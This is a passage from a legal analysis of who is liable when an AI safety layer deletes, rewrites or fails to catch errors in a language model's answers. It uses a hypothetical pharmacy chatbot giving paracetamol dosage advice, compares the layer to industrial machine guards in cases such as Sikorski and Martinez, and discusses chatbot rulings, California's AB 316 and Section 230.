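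Providers also know that customers filter answers, and often recommend filtering. In New York this knowledge would not defeat the defence, although it could support a claim for failure to warn. In New Jersey or New Mexico, the two sides would argue about what the provider should have foreseen. Every provider can foresee filtering in general, but it is much less obvious that an overdose rule will delete a dose limit for people with liver disease. The court in Fry faced the same problem with the step and the missing shield, and left it to the jury.

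*When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, points out that conduct nobody expected at the time of sale may become foreseeable as reports of it accumulate. If ten developers had complained that common filters were removing dosage exceptions, the provider could hardly argue that the eleventh case was unforeseeable.

### Applying the defence to cases A to D

The table covers cases where a court treats the draft answer as the product and the provider did not help choose or configure the layer.

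| Case | In New York | Where foreseeability matters |
|---|---|---|
| A. The layer misreads a correct draft | The defence should succeed | It should usually succeed, unless the provider could have foreseen the deletion and prevented it |
| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | It fails | It fails |
| C. The layer replaces a wrong dose with a new error | The provider cannot show that its draft was safe, but may win on causation | The provider will probably win, but the model's omission of the liver limit gives the customer an argument |
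| D. A sound rule deletes a sound sentence | It should succeed | A jury may have to decide, especially if the provider knew about such rules |

In case B, the provider cannot rely on a later modification, because the layer checked the model's draft and passed it to the customer unchanged. The provider could argue that a good layer would have caught the error, but failing to repair a product does not alter it. The provider also fails the first test in *Hoover*, because the answer was already dangerous when it left the server. The layer's failure may reduce the provider's share of the loss without removing it. The provider's best remaining argument is that a single wrong dose does not prove a defect in the model.

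Case C is difficult because the omission that injured the customer is in both the model's answer and the layer's rewrite. The layer corrected the figure of twelve tablets, but neither version gives the lower limit for cirrhosis. Under New Jersey's rule, a manufacturer stays liable if the defect that caused the injury existed both before and after the change. The provider would argue that the layer wrote a whole new sentence, including the false assurance about every adult. That argument is fairly strong here, but it would be weak if the layer had only changed "twelve" to "eight" in the model's sentence.

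In cases A and D, the draft was correct, so the customer would have to argue that the provider should have made its answers less likely to become wrong when a filter edits them. The model could, for instance, put both limits in one short sentence, so that a filter would be more likely to keep both or delete both. That might be a reasonable design for a medical model, but a general-purpose model would have to arrange every answer around filters the provider has never seen.

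Under *Liriano*, a provider that defeats a design claim may still be liable for failing to warn. In a New York case published by FindLaw, a manufacturer had learned that a buyer intended to disable a machine's safety devices, and whether it had warned the buyer adequately was a question for trial. Similarly, if the pharmacy's developer tells the provider's support staff that it plans to delete every sentence about overdoses, the provider should warn the developer that such sentences often contain dose limits. The warning has to go to the developer because the layer might delete one that the model puts in its answer.

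### When the provider's update breaks the layer

Sometimes the provider makes the later change. The June update described earlier moved the liver limit into a sentence that the layer deleted. An update can also leave a layer unable to catch wrong advice. Suppose the vendor's dose checker looks for doses written in numerals, such as "12 tablets", and compares them with an approved list. If the new version of the model writes numbers as words, the checker finds nothing to compare, and a draft that recommends twelve tablets reaches the customer.

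*Robinson* does not help the provider here, because it protects a manufacturer from changes made by others. The layer vendor might use it against the provider, arguing that its checker worked until another company changed the text. One weakness in that argument is that the checker itself has not changed. In a state where foreseeability matters, the customer could also argue that everyone in the business knows providers update their models.

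The provider's liability depends on the kind of failure that follows the update. If the checker misses a wrong dose, the error came from the model, and the provider is as exposed to liability as in case B. If the layer deletes correct advice, as it did after the June update, the customer's best claim against the provider is for failure to warn.

In New York, a manufacturer must warn about the dangers of using its product with another company's product if the combined use is known and foreseeable and its own product needs the other to work as intended. The need may come from design, mechanics or economics. The Court of Appeals set out this rule in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016), a case about two men who developed cancer after years of replacing asbestos seals on valves made by a company called Crane. Other companies had made the seals, but Crane's valves could not work in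 hot, high-pressure steam pipes without seals and insulation. Crane's own drawings specified asbestos, and it had sold asbestos material for replacements.

A language model can usually answer questions without a safety layer, so this rule would not cover most updates. It might cover a provider that sold a model with few built-in safeguards and told medical customers to add a particular filter. Crane also shows how unpredictable the outcome can be. One jury assigned the company 99% of the responsibility and another assigned it 4%, though both cases involved similar valves and the same disease.

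The third Restatement contains a more general duty to warn after a sale. Martin and Snyder (2000), in *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices*, a paper by lawyers for manufacturers, list its conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product creates a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
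- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A model provider has an account for every direct customer and can easily email them all, whereas a company that sold meat grinders in 1961 would struggle to find their owners thirty years later. The first condition is harder to meet, because the provider may not know that any safety layer depends on numerals in the model's answers. But it does know that it is about to change the model and that some customers check the model's answers with software.

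The provider's duty should therefore be to give notice of the update, without predicting what each layer will do. A useful notice would include the date, the new version's name, any known changes in format or in what the model refuses to answer, and how long the old version will stay available. If the provider's tests show that dose limits now appear in a different part of the answer, the notice should include that too. Not every state recognises a duty to warn after a sale, and the provider could object that this is one. But the provider delivers the new version itself, so a court might apply the ordinary duty to warn about a product at the time of supply.

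The customer would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Liriano's case, the federal appeal court let the jury infer from the missing label and the accident that a label would have prevented the injury, unless Hobart produced evidence to the contrary. Bowbeer (a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M) and Killoran object that Liriano could not read English. With software, there may be better evidence, such as how the developer responded to earlier notices. If it reran its dosage questions after each one, it would probably have done so again, but if it ignored several in a row, another would probably not have prevented the customer's injury.

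### Can a provider leave the filter to the buyer?

A provider may offer its own optional safety filter. If the pharmacy declines it and a wrong dose reaches a customer, the provider will argue that the pharmacy chose to go without it. New York courts accept this argument under conditions set out in a case about school buses.

In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), a bus reversed into a driver in a parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse gear. The bus company's president, Kevin Clifford, knew about the alarm but declined it because "it screams" and the yard was in a residential area where neighbours already complained about noise. He told the drivers to sound the ordinary horn instead. The Court of Appeals ruled for the manufacturer.

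Under the court's test, a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if three things are true:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
- The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for the use the buyer has in mind.

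The court applied this test to rented machines in 2019. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a tree slid past its bucket into the open cab and crushed him. A plexiglass door, available for $800 to $1,000, might have saved him, but the rental company had bought the $22,000 loader without one. The lower courts held that a manufacturer could not rely on *Scarangella* when the buyer rents its products to the public. Chief Judge DiFiore disagreed in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* and ordered a new trial. The loader took up to 150 attachments, and supplying every safety device for them all could make it too expensive. The rental company knew its customers and could refuse unsuitable jobs. It also had a financial reason to be careful, because an injured customer could sue it.

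Judge Rivera dissented because Fasolas may never have known that the door existed. In Rivera's view, the person who uses the machine, or someone who controls its use, must have enough information to make the choice. The pharmacy's customer is in the same position as Fasolas, unaware that the pharmacy turned a filter down. Under the majority's approach, the customer's lack of knowledge would not by itself make the provider liable.

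The provider would still have to meet the conditions. A general-purpose model easily meets the one about normal uses, since people can safely draft letters with it without a medical filter, but a model sold for dosage advice might not. The parties could also dispute whether the buyer knew the filter was available. New York Appellate Digest's *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck* (2021) reports a case in which a truck without a reversing alarm ran over a worker. The claim went ahead because the employer testified that he had not known he could buy an alarm. Mentioning the filter only deep in the documentation might not be enough to show that the buyer knew about it. If the developer knew about the filter and never mentioned it to the pharmacy, a court would also have to decide which of them was the buyer.

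The provider's argument is weakest on whether the pharmacy could weigh the risks. Clifford understood reversing buses as well as anyone. The pharmacy understands paracetamol, but it doesn't know how often the model gets doses wrong or how many of those errors the filter would catch. A provider that wants to rely on the pharmacy's choice should give it those figures.

*Scarangella* also helps the provider only against the complaint that the filter should have been standard. The customer in case E can still argue that the model itself was defective. Other courts may be less willing to accept the buyer's choice. Martin and Snyder describe an Alabama case in which a tractor rolled over and killed its driver. The manufacturer had offered rollover protection as an option but knew that people used its machines on steep slopes, and the court upheld a verdict against it. An optional device may even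 help the claimant. In a case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, a worker fell from a lift with a chain across its entrance, and the manufacturer's own optional self-closing gate showed that a safer design was possible.

Martin and Snyder think the most cautious course is to make the safety device standard and let the buyer remove it. For a model provider, that would mean supplying the filter switched on. This is sensible advice, but it has limits in New York, where the maker of a forklift with a removable guard still faced a possible trial in *Lopez*. The provider would be safer if, when a customer turned the filter off, it also explained the risk and recorded the decision.

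The filter also has to be usable. If it blocked so many harmless answers about medicines that the pharmacy could not run its service, the pharmacy might switch it off, for much the same reason the owner in *Hoover* gave up on the plastic shield. The pharmacy could be liable for that decision, but the provider could not avoid liability just by showing that the pharmacy had switched the filter off. It would first have to show that the filter worked well enough for a pharmacy to keep it on.

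## When do the layer's maker, the developer and the deployer answer for it?

Factories often buy a press from one company and its safety guards from another, as Sharp did in *Davis v. Komatsu*. When a guard fails to protect a worker, a court may have to decide whether the guard's maker should pay for an injury caused by another company's machine. Several of these cases concern light curtains, and they are the nearest precedents for a claim against the vendor of a safety layer.

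### Guards that the factory disabled

The clearest win for a guard's maker came in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Sikorski v. Link Electric & Safety Control Co* (1997). Tool Producers, a factory, had bought a used press first sold to General Motors in 1956. It rebuilt the press in 1989 and added Link's light curtains, universal devices not designed for any particular machine. Tool Producers made its own brackets and fitted the curtains using Link's manual.

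How far a light curtain must be from a press depends on how fast the press can stop. Safety regulations set the distance using a reach speed of 63 inches per second, so if the press takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 31.5 inches away. Link could not know how well a customer's brakes worked, but it supplied a chart of the distances. At Tool Producers, the required gap left enough room for someone to stand between the curtain and the press without breaking the beam. Link instructed customers to add a barrier or a second curtain in that case, and the factory fitted a second curtain.

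To speed up production, a supervisor then had someone rewire the second curtain so that it did nothing. In July 1991 Michael Sikorski, a 19-year-old student with a summer job, worked on the press for the first time. He leaned back in to remove some scrap, and a co-worker who did not see him started the machine. Sikorski lost his right arm and the fingers of his left hand.

The court rejected Sikorski's argument that Link should have installed the curtains, or at least inspected the installation. Under Ohio law, the test is whether a product was defective when it left its maker's control, and nobody claimed that the curtains were. A duty to inspect would force manufacturers to keep visiting their customers, and the court feared that it might extend to smoke detectors. Link did have to provide adequate instructions, and Sikorski's expert admitted that following them would have prevented the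 accident. The court also rejected the argument that the curtain was too easy to disable, noting that its wiring was in a locked box. A jury awarded Sikorski more than $4 million against Tool Producers.

New York's Appellate Division had already reached a similar result in *Frey v. Rockford Safety Equipment Co* (1989). Mary Frey's employer had fitted a switch that let a punch press run without its barrier, and the press injured her. The makers of two safety components did not know about the switch. The court relied on *Robinson* to clear them of both defective design and failure to warn. The ruling on warnings is less secure since *Liriano*, but a maker that had never heard of such switches would probably still win.

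### Guards with a fault of their own

Pennsylvania courts have been less protective when the worker's complaint is about the guard itself. In the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Myers v. Triad Controls, Inc.* (1998), a large die (the tool that shapes the metal) kept triggering a light curtain made by Triad. A maintenance worker disconnected the curtain so the press could run. By the next day someone had put the original die back, but nobody had reconnected the curtain. A green light on its control panel was still on, because it lit up whether or not the curtain could stop the press. Marlon Myers took the light to mean he was safe, reached into the press and injured his hand.

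The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had disabled the guard. The appeal court reversed the dismissal because Myers was complaining about the misleading green light, a part of the design that the rewiring had not changed. An engineer had testified that Triad could have fitted an indicator that showed whether the curtain was working. A jury could therefore decide whether the design was defective, even if Triad could not have foreseen the rewiring.

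Triad was also a defendant in *Martinez v. Triad Controls, Inc* (2009), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, this time alongside the maker of the press, Ingersoll-Rand. Two men worked side by side at the press, which could take a set of start buttons for each man. With both sets in place, it would start only when all four hands were on the buttons. The factory had replaced one set with a dummy plug, so one man could start the press while the other was reaching into it. In July 2003 the press came down on Fernando Martinez's right hand, and he lost several fingers.

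The police tested the light curtains that day and found that they worked. Martinez's expert inspected them 27 months later and found one badly adjusted, with its lower lights out. The judge, Bruce Kauffman, considered each alleged defect separately.

| Product | Alleged defect | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | It let the press run when some of its beams had failed | A jury may decide | Beams can wear out, and a partly broken guard can make workers less careful |
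| Light curtain | Its height was adjustable, so a factory could mount it too high | Dismissed | A factory could also get a permanent mounting wrong |
| Press | It lacked a controller to detect one man starting it while the other reached in | Dismissed | The expert had not tested the idea, and it might need reprogramming for each pair of workers |
| Press | Its controls were movable | Claim continues | Ingersoll-Rand had not specifically challenged it |
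| Press | It had inadequate warnings | Dismissed | Martinez could not read English, and the maker had no reason to expect Spanish-speaking users |

Both makers cited federal regulations that make the employer responsible for guarding a press. The Ohio court had counted those regulations in Link's favour, but Kauffman held that in Pennsylvania a manufacturer cannot pass its duty to make a safe product on to the buyer. Neither his decision nor *Myers* establishes that a Triad curtain was defective. Kauffman was deciding only which claims could go to trial, and the court in *Myers* had only sent the case to a jury, although he wrote that it had found Triad liable.

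Link won because its curtain was sound, its instructions were clear, and the factory had both fitted and disabled the curtain. A layer vendor would have the same defence in case E if the developer had switched the layer off, but would lose much of that protection if its control panel still displayed "medical filter active". A vendor can't test its layer with every model, but it can copy Link's chart by giving developers a test procedure, such as running 500 dosage answers through the layer and counting how many exceptions it removes.

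### Where the comparison fails

A light curtain can only stop a press, so if it trips by mistake, the factory loses a few seconds. A layer that rewrites text can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one, as in case A, or write a false sentence, as in case C. Link could argue that Danly's press had crushed Sikorski's arm and that its own product had not made the press more dangerous. The vendor in case A cannot argue this, because its layer's edit created the danger. A layer that only blocks answers is closer to a light curtain, although a refusal could also harm someone who has just taken too many tablets and needs to be told to get help.

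The Ohio court's worry about constant inspections is weaker for a hosted layer, as it is for a hosted model. A layer vendor may have each customer's settings on its own servers, and it could automatically email any customer that had left the layer in "inspect only" mode for three months. Judging whether a setting suits a particular pharmacy would be much harder, and a vendor could still reasonably leave that to the developer.

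The industrial cases also reflect the American system of workers' compensation, which usually pays injured workers without proof of fault but stops them from suing their employer for negligence. Sikorski, for example, had to prove an intentional wrong to recover from Tool Producers. Many injured workers therefore have a strong reason to look for a defect in the machine or its guard. The pharmacy's customer can sue the pharmacy for negligence, so has less need to prove a case against the vendor.

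### Protection undertaken carelessly

American law generally does not require a company to protect strangers from a danger that someone else created. A company that undertakes to protect them, however, must do so with reasonable care. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who provides a service to another and should recognise that third persons need it for their protection. If the provider is careless and a third person suffers physical harm, the provider may be liable on any of these grounds:

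- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

The layer vendor's website might promise to stop dangerous advice about medicines, and the pharmacy's developer might buy the layer for that reason. The pharmacy's customer is a third person, and liver damage is physical harm. A hosted layer that checks every answer also looks more like a continuing service than the device Link shipped. The vendor could reply that it sells a product, so the customer must prove a defect. It might also claim federal immunity for filtering tools.

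Courts usually decide whether carelessness increased the risk by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the service. In case A, the customer would have read the liver limit if there had been no layer, so the vendor made matters worse. In case B, the layer let through a wrong dose that would have reached the customer anyway. In case C, the layer wrote the sentence that the customer followed, but the draft had recommended twelve tablets, which would have been even more dangerous. The vendor could argue that its layer reduced the risk, so the customer might do better with a claim that the product was defective.

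The vendor in case A might make a similar argument about its customers as a whole, since a layer can reduce the total number of wrong answers and still spoil some right ones, as in the earlier example where the error rate fell from 10% to 8.5%. But the section is about harm to the injured person, and an improvement for other customers did not protect this one. The more natural comparison is between this customer's answer with and without the layer. The overall figures would still matter when the court decided whether the vendor had been careless.

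The other two grounds matter most in case B, where the layer did not add to the danger. The pharmacy owes its customers reasonable care. If it left dose checking entirely to the vendor, the vendor may have taken over that duty. Some courts reject this ground if the client kept its own duties and the service only added to them. A vendor whose contract left the pharmacy responsible for reviewing medical answers would cite those decisions.

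Reliance may be easier to prove. The customer probably never knew that a safety layer existed, but the section also covers reliance by the vendor's client. If the pharmacy had a pharmacist review a hundred answers a week and stopped after reading the vendor's promise, the missed dose could result from that reliance. The customer would have to show that the review would probably have caught the error in time. A weekly sample might well have missed a single wrong answer, but it would probably have caught one that the assistant gave every day.

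The vendor's duty also depends on what it promised. "Flags possible medication errors for review" is a smaller promise than "prevents medication errors". A vendor that clearly states its layer reads each message separately has not promised to notice a disease that the customer mentioned two messages earlier. But if a salesperson told the pharmacy that the layer understands the whole conversation, a sentence in the technical documentation might not correct that impression.

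### The business that runs the chatbot

The best-known ruling on a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

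Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

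A pharmacy customer could use the same reasoning without knowing whether the model or the layer made the mistake. But this was a small claim, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers had no reason to consider how much testing would have been reasonable, or whether a supplier should share the loss. A pharmacy with good test records would have a better defence than Air Canada did.

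In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, because its chatbot had falsely told users that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the court regarded the chatbot as part of the company's own organisation and held that correct training data would not excuse the company. Aesthetify also argued that an outside firm had built and configured the chatbot, but the court held the company responsible for its contractor's work too.

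After the complaint, Aesthetify added an instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". The court treated this easy repair as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the false answers before launch. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, but may allow it as evidence of control if the defendant denies having control. Aesthetify's filter has the same weakness as the pharmacy's overdose rule. It would also remove true statements about other doctors the company had employed who did hold specialist titles.

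According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this ruling and *Moffatt* may point to a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. The decisions don't go quite that far. In *Moffatt*, Rivers applied a test of reasonable care, and in the German case a consumer association sought an order to stop misleading advertising, so nobody had to prove an injury.

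Another German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. According to ASIS International, the court found a disclaimer insufficient and noted that only Google could correct the algorithm. Google said it would appeal. If other courts follow this approach, a line under the chat window telling customers to ask a pharmacist would not by itself protect the pharmacy.

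DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. The closest American disputes were over whether chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

### The developer who joins the parts

None of these rulings decided what a chatbot's builder owed to the injured person or to the business that hired the builder. In *Sikorski*, Tool Producers both fitted the curtains and used the press, but here two companies split those roles. The developer chose where to put the layer and how to act on its results, while the pharmacy runs the service and knows more about its customers. If the model and the layer work badly together, the developer is the more natural defendant because it combined them. If the pharmacy later ordered the developer to turn a filter off, the pharmacy would be more like the supervisor who had the curtain rewired.

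The table shows how this reasoning applies to the five versions of the pharmacy case under American negligence and product liability law. The pharmacy could be sued in every version because it gave its customer the answer, and it may seek contribution from the others.

| Case | Layer vendor | Application developer |
|---|---|---|
| A. The layer misreads a correct draft | Exposed, because its layer created the danger | Exposed if it chose a setting the vendor had advised against, or did not test the layer with dosage answers |
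| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | Exposed if it undertook to catch wrong doses and the pharmacy relied on this | Exposed if a medical product needed a stronger check |
| C. The layer replaces a wrong dose with a new error | Exposed for the false sentence, though it may argue that it reduced the danger | Exposed if it let the layer write medical advice without a reliable source |
| D. Model and layer are each sound, but the edited text misleads | Exposed mainly for a failure to warn, if it knew that the rule could remove dose limits | The most exposed, because it combined the parts |
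| E. The layer was off | Probably protected, unless the layer appeared to be on | Exposed if it switched the layer off or did not notice that it had stopped |

In case D, responsibility also depends on who wrote the rule. If the vendor supplied a ready-made overdose rule and recommended it for pharmacies, it helped create the problem. If the developer wrote the rule in the vendor's general-purpose editor, the vendor's position is closer to Link's. A developer that followed the pharmacy's written instructions could argue that the pharmacy should bear most of the loss. But a pharmacist may not realise that a rule about overdoses will also delete a maximum dose, and a developer that had seen this happen in testing should have told the pharmacy.

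### Settings that decide what gets through

Every developer has to decide what the application should do when the safety layer stops responding. A system "fails open" if it lets traffic through during a fault, and "fails closed" if it blocks it. In *Martinez*, the complaint was that the curtain failed open, letting the press keep running when some of the curtain's beams stopped working.

Suppose the pharmacy's layer works 99.9% of the time and the assistant answers 100 dosage questions an hour. The layer would be unavailable for nearly nine hours a year, and the assistant would get about 876 questions in that time. If 2% of the drafts contain a wrong dose and the layer normally catches half of those, failing open would send about nine extra wrong answers to customers each year. Failing closed would leave 876 customers without an answer, and a few of them might need urgent advice about an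 overdose.

Kauffman saw no sign that a fail-safe design would make the light curtain less useful. A layer vendor or developer could offer evidence that such a design would make its product less useful, since silence is not always the safe option in medicine. But showing a fixed message when the layer is down would be better than either silence or unchecked answers. The message, approved by a pharmacist, could direct customers to the printed leaflet, a telephone number and emergency help. This would cost very little, so a developer that let unchecked answers through would find that choice hard to defend.

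A time limit can have the same effect as failing open. If the application waits two seconds for the layer and then shows the draft, it will skip the check whenever the layer takes longer than that. The developer would have given up protection for speed, as Tool Producers did. Long answers may take the longest to check, and they could also contain the most exceptions and warnings.

A guard can also be on but too weak for the task. In *Bingham v. CTS Corp* (California Court of Appeal, 1991), a press had a light curtain with fifteen beams and could run with up to seven of their receivers switched off. A supervisor switched off seven so that William Bingham could make metal boxes without stopping the machine. The supervisor also moved the two-handed start buttons out of reach and had him use a foot pedal. Bingham accidentally pressed the pedal while reaching through the press, which crushed his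 wrist.

California has an exception to the workers' compensation rule for employers that knowingly remove a guard from a power press. Bingham's employer argued that its supervisor had not physically removed anything. The court held that making a guard useless for the task was enough, and upheld a jury's finding of $1,181,700 in damages, before deductions for compensation and settlements Bingham had already received. The exception applies only if the press's manufacturer had supplied or specified the guard and the employer knew this. The manufacturer's manuals called for a light curtain for this kind of work, which helped Bingham win.

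That statute covers only power presses, but a plaintiff could make a similar argument against a developer that sets its medical filter so low that it misses most wrong doses. Even if the layer was on, a court could find that it gave customers no useful protection. If the vendor's guide recommended a stricter setting for medical products, the guide would be evidence against the developer, as the manuals were in *Bingham*. The strictest setting is not necessarily the safest, because it may delete more correct advice. A developer that tested several settings on dosage questions and kept the results could explain its choice far better than one that accepted the default.

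### What American legislation adds

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the bill that created the section, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

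This wording probably covers every company in the pharmacy's chain. The model provider developed the model, the layer vendor developed its own classifier, and the developer and the pharmacy used both. The section does not define "modified", so a court may have to decide whether editing a model's answers counts as modifying the model. A vendor whose layer contains AI would gain little by arguing that it doesn't, since the section already covers the vendor as the layer's developer. The argument might matter to the seller of a simple word filter, which may not meet the section's definition of AI.

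The section does not by itself make any of these companies liable. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The vendor in case A could not argue that its classifier had deleted the liver limit on its own initiative, but it could try to prove that the developer had ignored its advice on settings, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The foreseeability argument comes close to the forbidden one, because a company may call its AI's behaviour unforeseeable for the same reason that it calls the AI autonomous. Courts will have to distinguish harms that reasonable testing could not have revealed from harms that the company did not look for.

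The bill's opponents worried about this overlap before the bill passed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or another company's fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that such evidence was still allowed. The analysis found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and cited *Moffatt* as an example of a defendant trying to. It quotes a news report in which Air Canada calls its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but that phrase was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

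Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further in defining a modifier. A company counted as a developer if it intentionally and substantially modified an AI system, which meant deliberately making a change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. An overdose rule that spoils dosage advice would not normally create that risk, and the Act gave injured people no right to sue. The legislature has since postponed and reopened the law, so its 2024 wording is more useful as a model definition than as a guide to current duties.

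The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, fits the pharmacy's case more closely. It would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems and make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system. The pharmacy and the model provider would disagree about whether a separate layer modifies the model, as they would under New York's modification defence. Under the bill, however, if the layer does modify the model, the pharmacy could also be liable for a defect as if it had developed the system.

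The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits a model that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits a layer that deletes a dose limit from a model's answer.

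## Who answers when the rewritten words are false or defamatory?

The workers in the press cases all suffered physical injuries. A rewritten answer can also harm the person it describes, for example by accusing a pharmacist of a crime. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it rarely helps someone who has lost only a reputation or a job. That person would normally sue for defamation, a false statement made to others that damages someone's reputation.

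### Are words a product?

American courts are reluctant to call words a product even when they lead to physical injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use almost like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

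A wrong dose in a rewritten answer looks much like a wrong entry in the encyclopedia, but Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, while the vendor of a safety layer sells a tool that checks and edits text.

Sayidali explains in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that courts try to separate a container from its contents, such as a printed book from the sonnets in it. The *Garcia* court made this distinction for the Character.AI app. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the distinction is illusory because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing its output.

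The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment, which limits liability for speech, gives users a right to receive the chatbot's output. The court was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and the case settled before it could return to the question. Goldman replies that words strung together are plainly speech, and that the harder question is who the speaker is. By relying on the listeners' rights, the companies avoided that question, which left them free to deny being publishers in a later defamation case. Peter Henderson, in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), argues that the First Amendment probably protects such output, partly because a model's creators may be speaking through it. Even if the output is speech, its makers can be liable for defamation.

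### Section 230

A federal statute from 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, often protects online companies from claims over what other people write. A defendant that relies on its main rule has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. The definition is broad and mentions software that filters, analyses, digests or translates content.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information. A defamation claim does.
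3. Someone else provided the information. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it has no protection.

The leading case on the third condition is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website, which matched people looking for rooms, made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the searches based on them, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

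The court added an example that could also apply to a safety layer. A website that removes obscenities from a user's message, or shortens it, keeps its protection if the edit has nothing to do with what makes the message illegal. But it loses that protection if it deletes the "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork.

A model provider will struggle to meet the third condition because its own model writes the text. Henderson notes that Justice Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court has said Section 230 probably would not cover generative AI. A system that only pieces together passages from other people's websites has a better argument. Henderson also points out that the more a company shapes its model's answers to make them safe, the weaker its claim to protection becomes.

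The layer vendor is better placed to defend itself because it receives the draft from another company. If its layer passes on a defamatory draft unchanged, the vendor can plausibly argue that someone else provided the information. The pharmacy could try the same argument, but its developer's instructions helped to produce the answer.

Section 230 also offers less protection than it did. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026) object that the statute's main benefit was ending weak cases early. A small vendor with a good defence may now have to pay for more of a lawsuit before it wins.

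### Does deleting differ from composing?

Section 230 separately protects companies that supply tools for restricting access to material that a provider or user considers objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that this provision protected Kaspersky from a suit by the maker of a program that showed users advertisements, which Kaspersky's security software had blocked. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the court denied this protection to a security company accused of blocking a rival's products to harm competition. In 2023, in the same dispute, it held that calling those products "malicious" and a "threat" could be a false statement of fact. A company whose safety layer explains its deletions takes a similar risk if an explanation wrongly calls a source fraudulent.

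A vendor whose layer only deletes text would rely on *Zango*. Deletion restricts access, and Congress wanted companies to develop filters. The vendor could raise the defence in case A too, because the provision is not limited to defamation. The customer complains that the layer removed the liver limit, and the statute protects restricting access to text.

The customer would answer that the harm came from the remaining text, which looked like complete advice. A person libelled because the layer deleted a "not" has a stronger argument, since the layer created the false accusation. The example in *Roommates.com* supports this argument, although the website in that example removed the word in order to create a libel. A vendor could argue that an accidental deletion is different, and the example does not settle that question.

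A layer that composes new text has a weaker case. Supplying a sentence does not restrict access to anything, and the vendor is at least partly responsible for creating that sentence. The vendor could argue that the statute's definition includes tools that digest and translate content, which requires choosing new words. This argument is reasonable when the draft was already defamatory and the rewrite keeps its meaning, but poor when the accusation first appears in the rewrite.

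The better test is therefore whether the edit created the false meaning, since deleting words can create one and rewriting them doesn't have to. No court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to an AI safety layer, so a vendor should not assume that it protects a layer that only deletes text.

### Three edits that defame

Suppose that a regulator investigated an invented pharmacist, Ellen Hale, and cleared her. Someone then asks the pharmacy's assistant about her.

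| Edit | Draft answer | Delivered answer |
|---|---|---|
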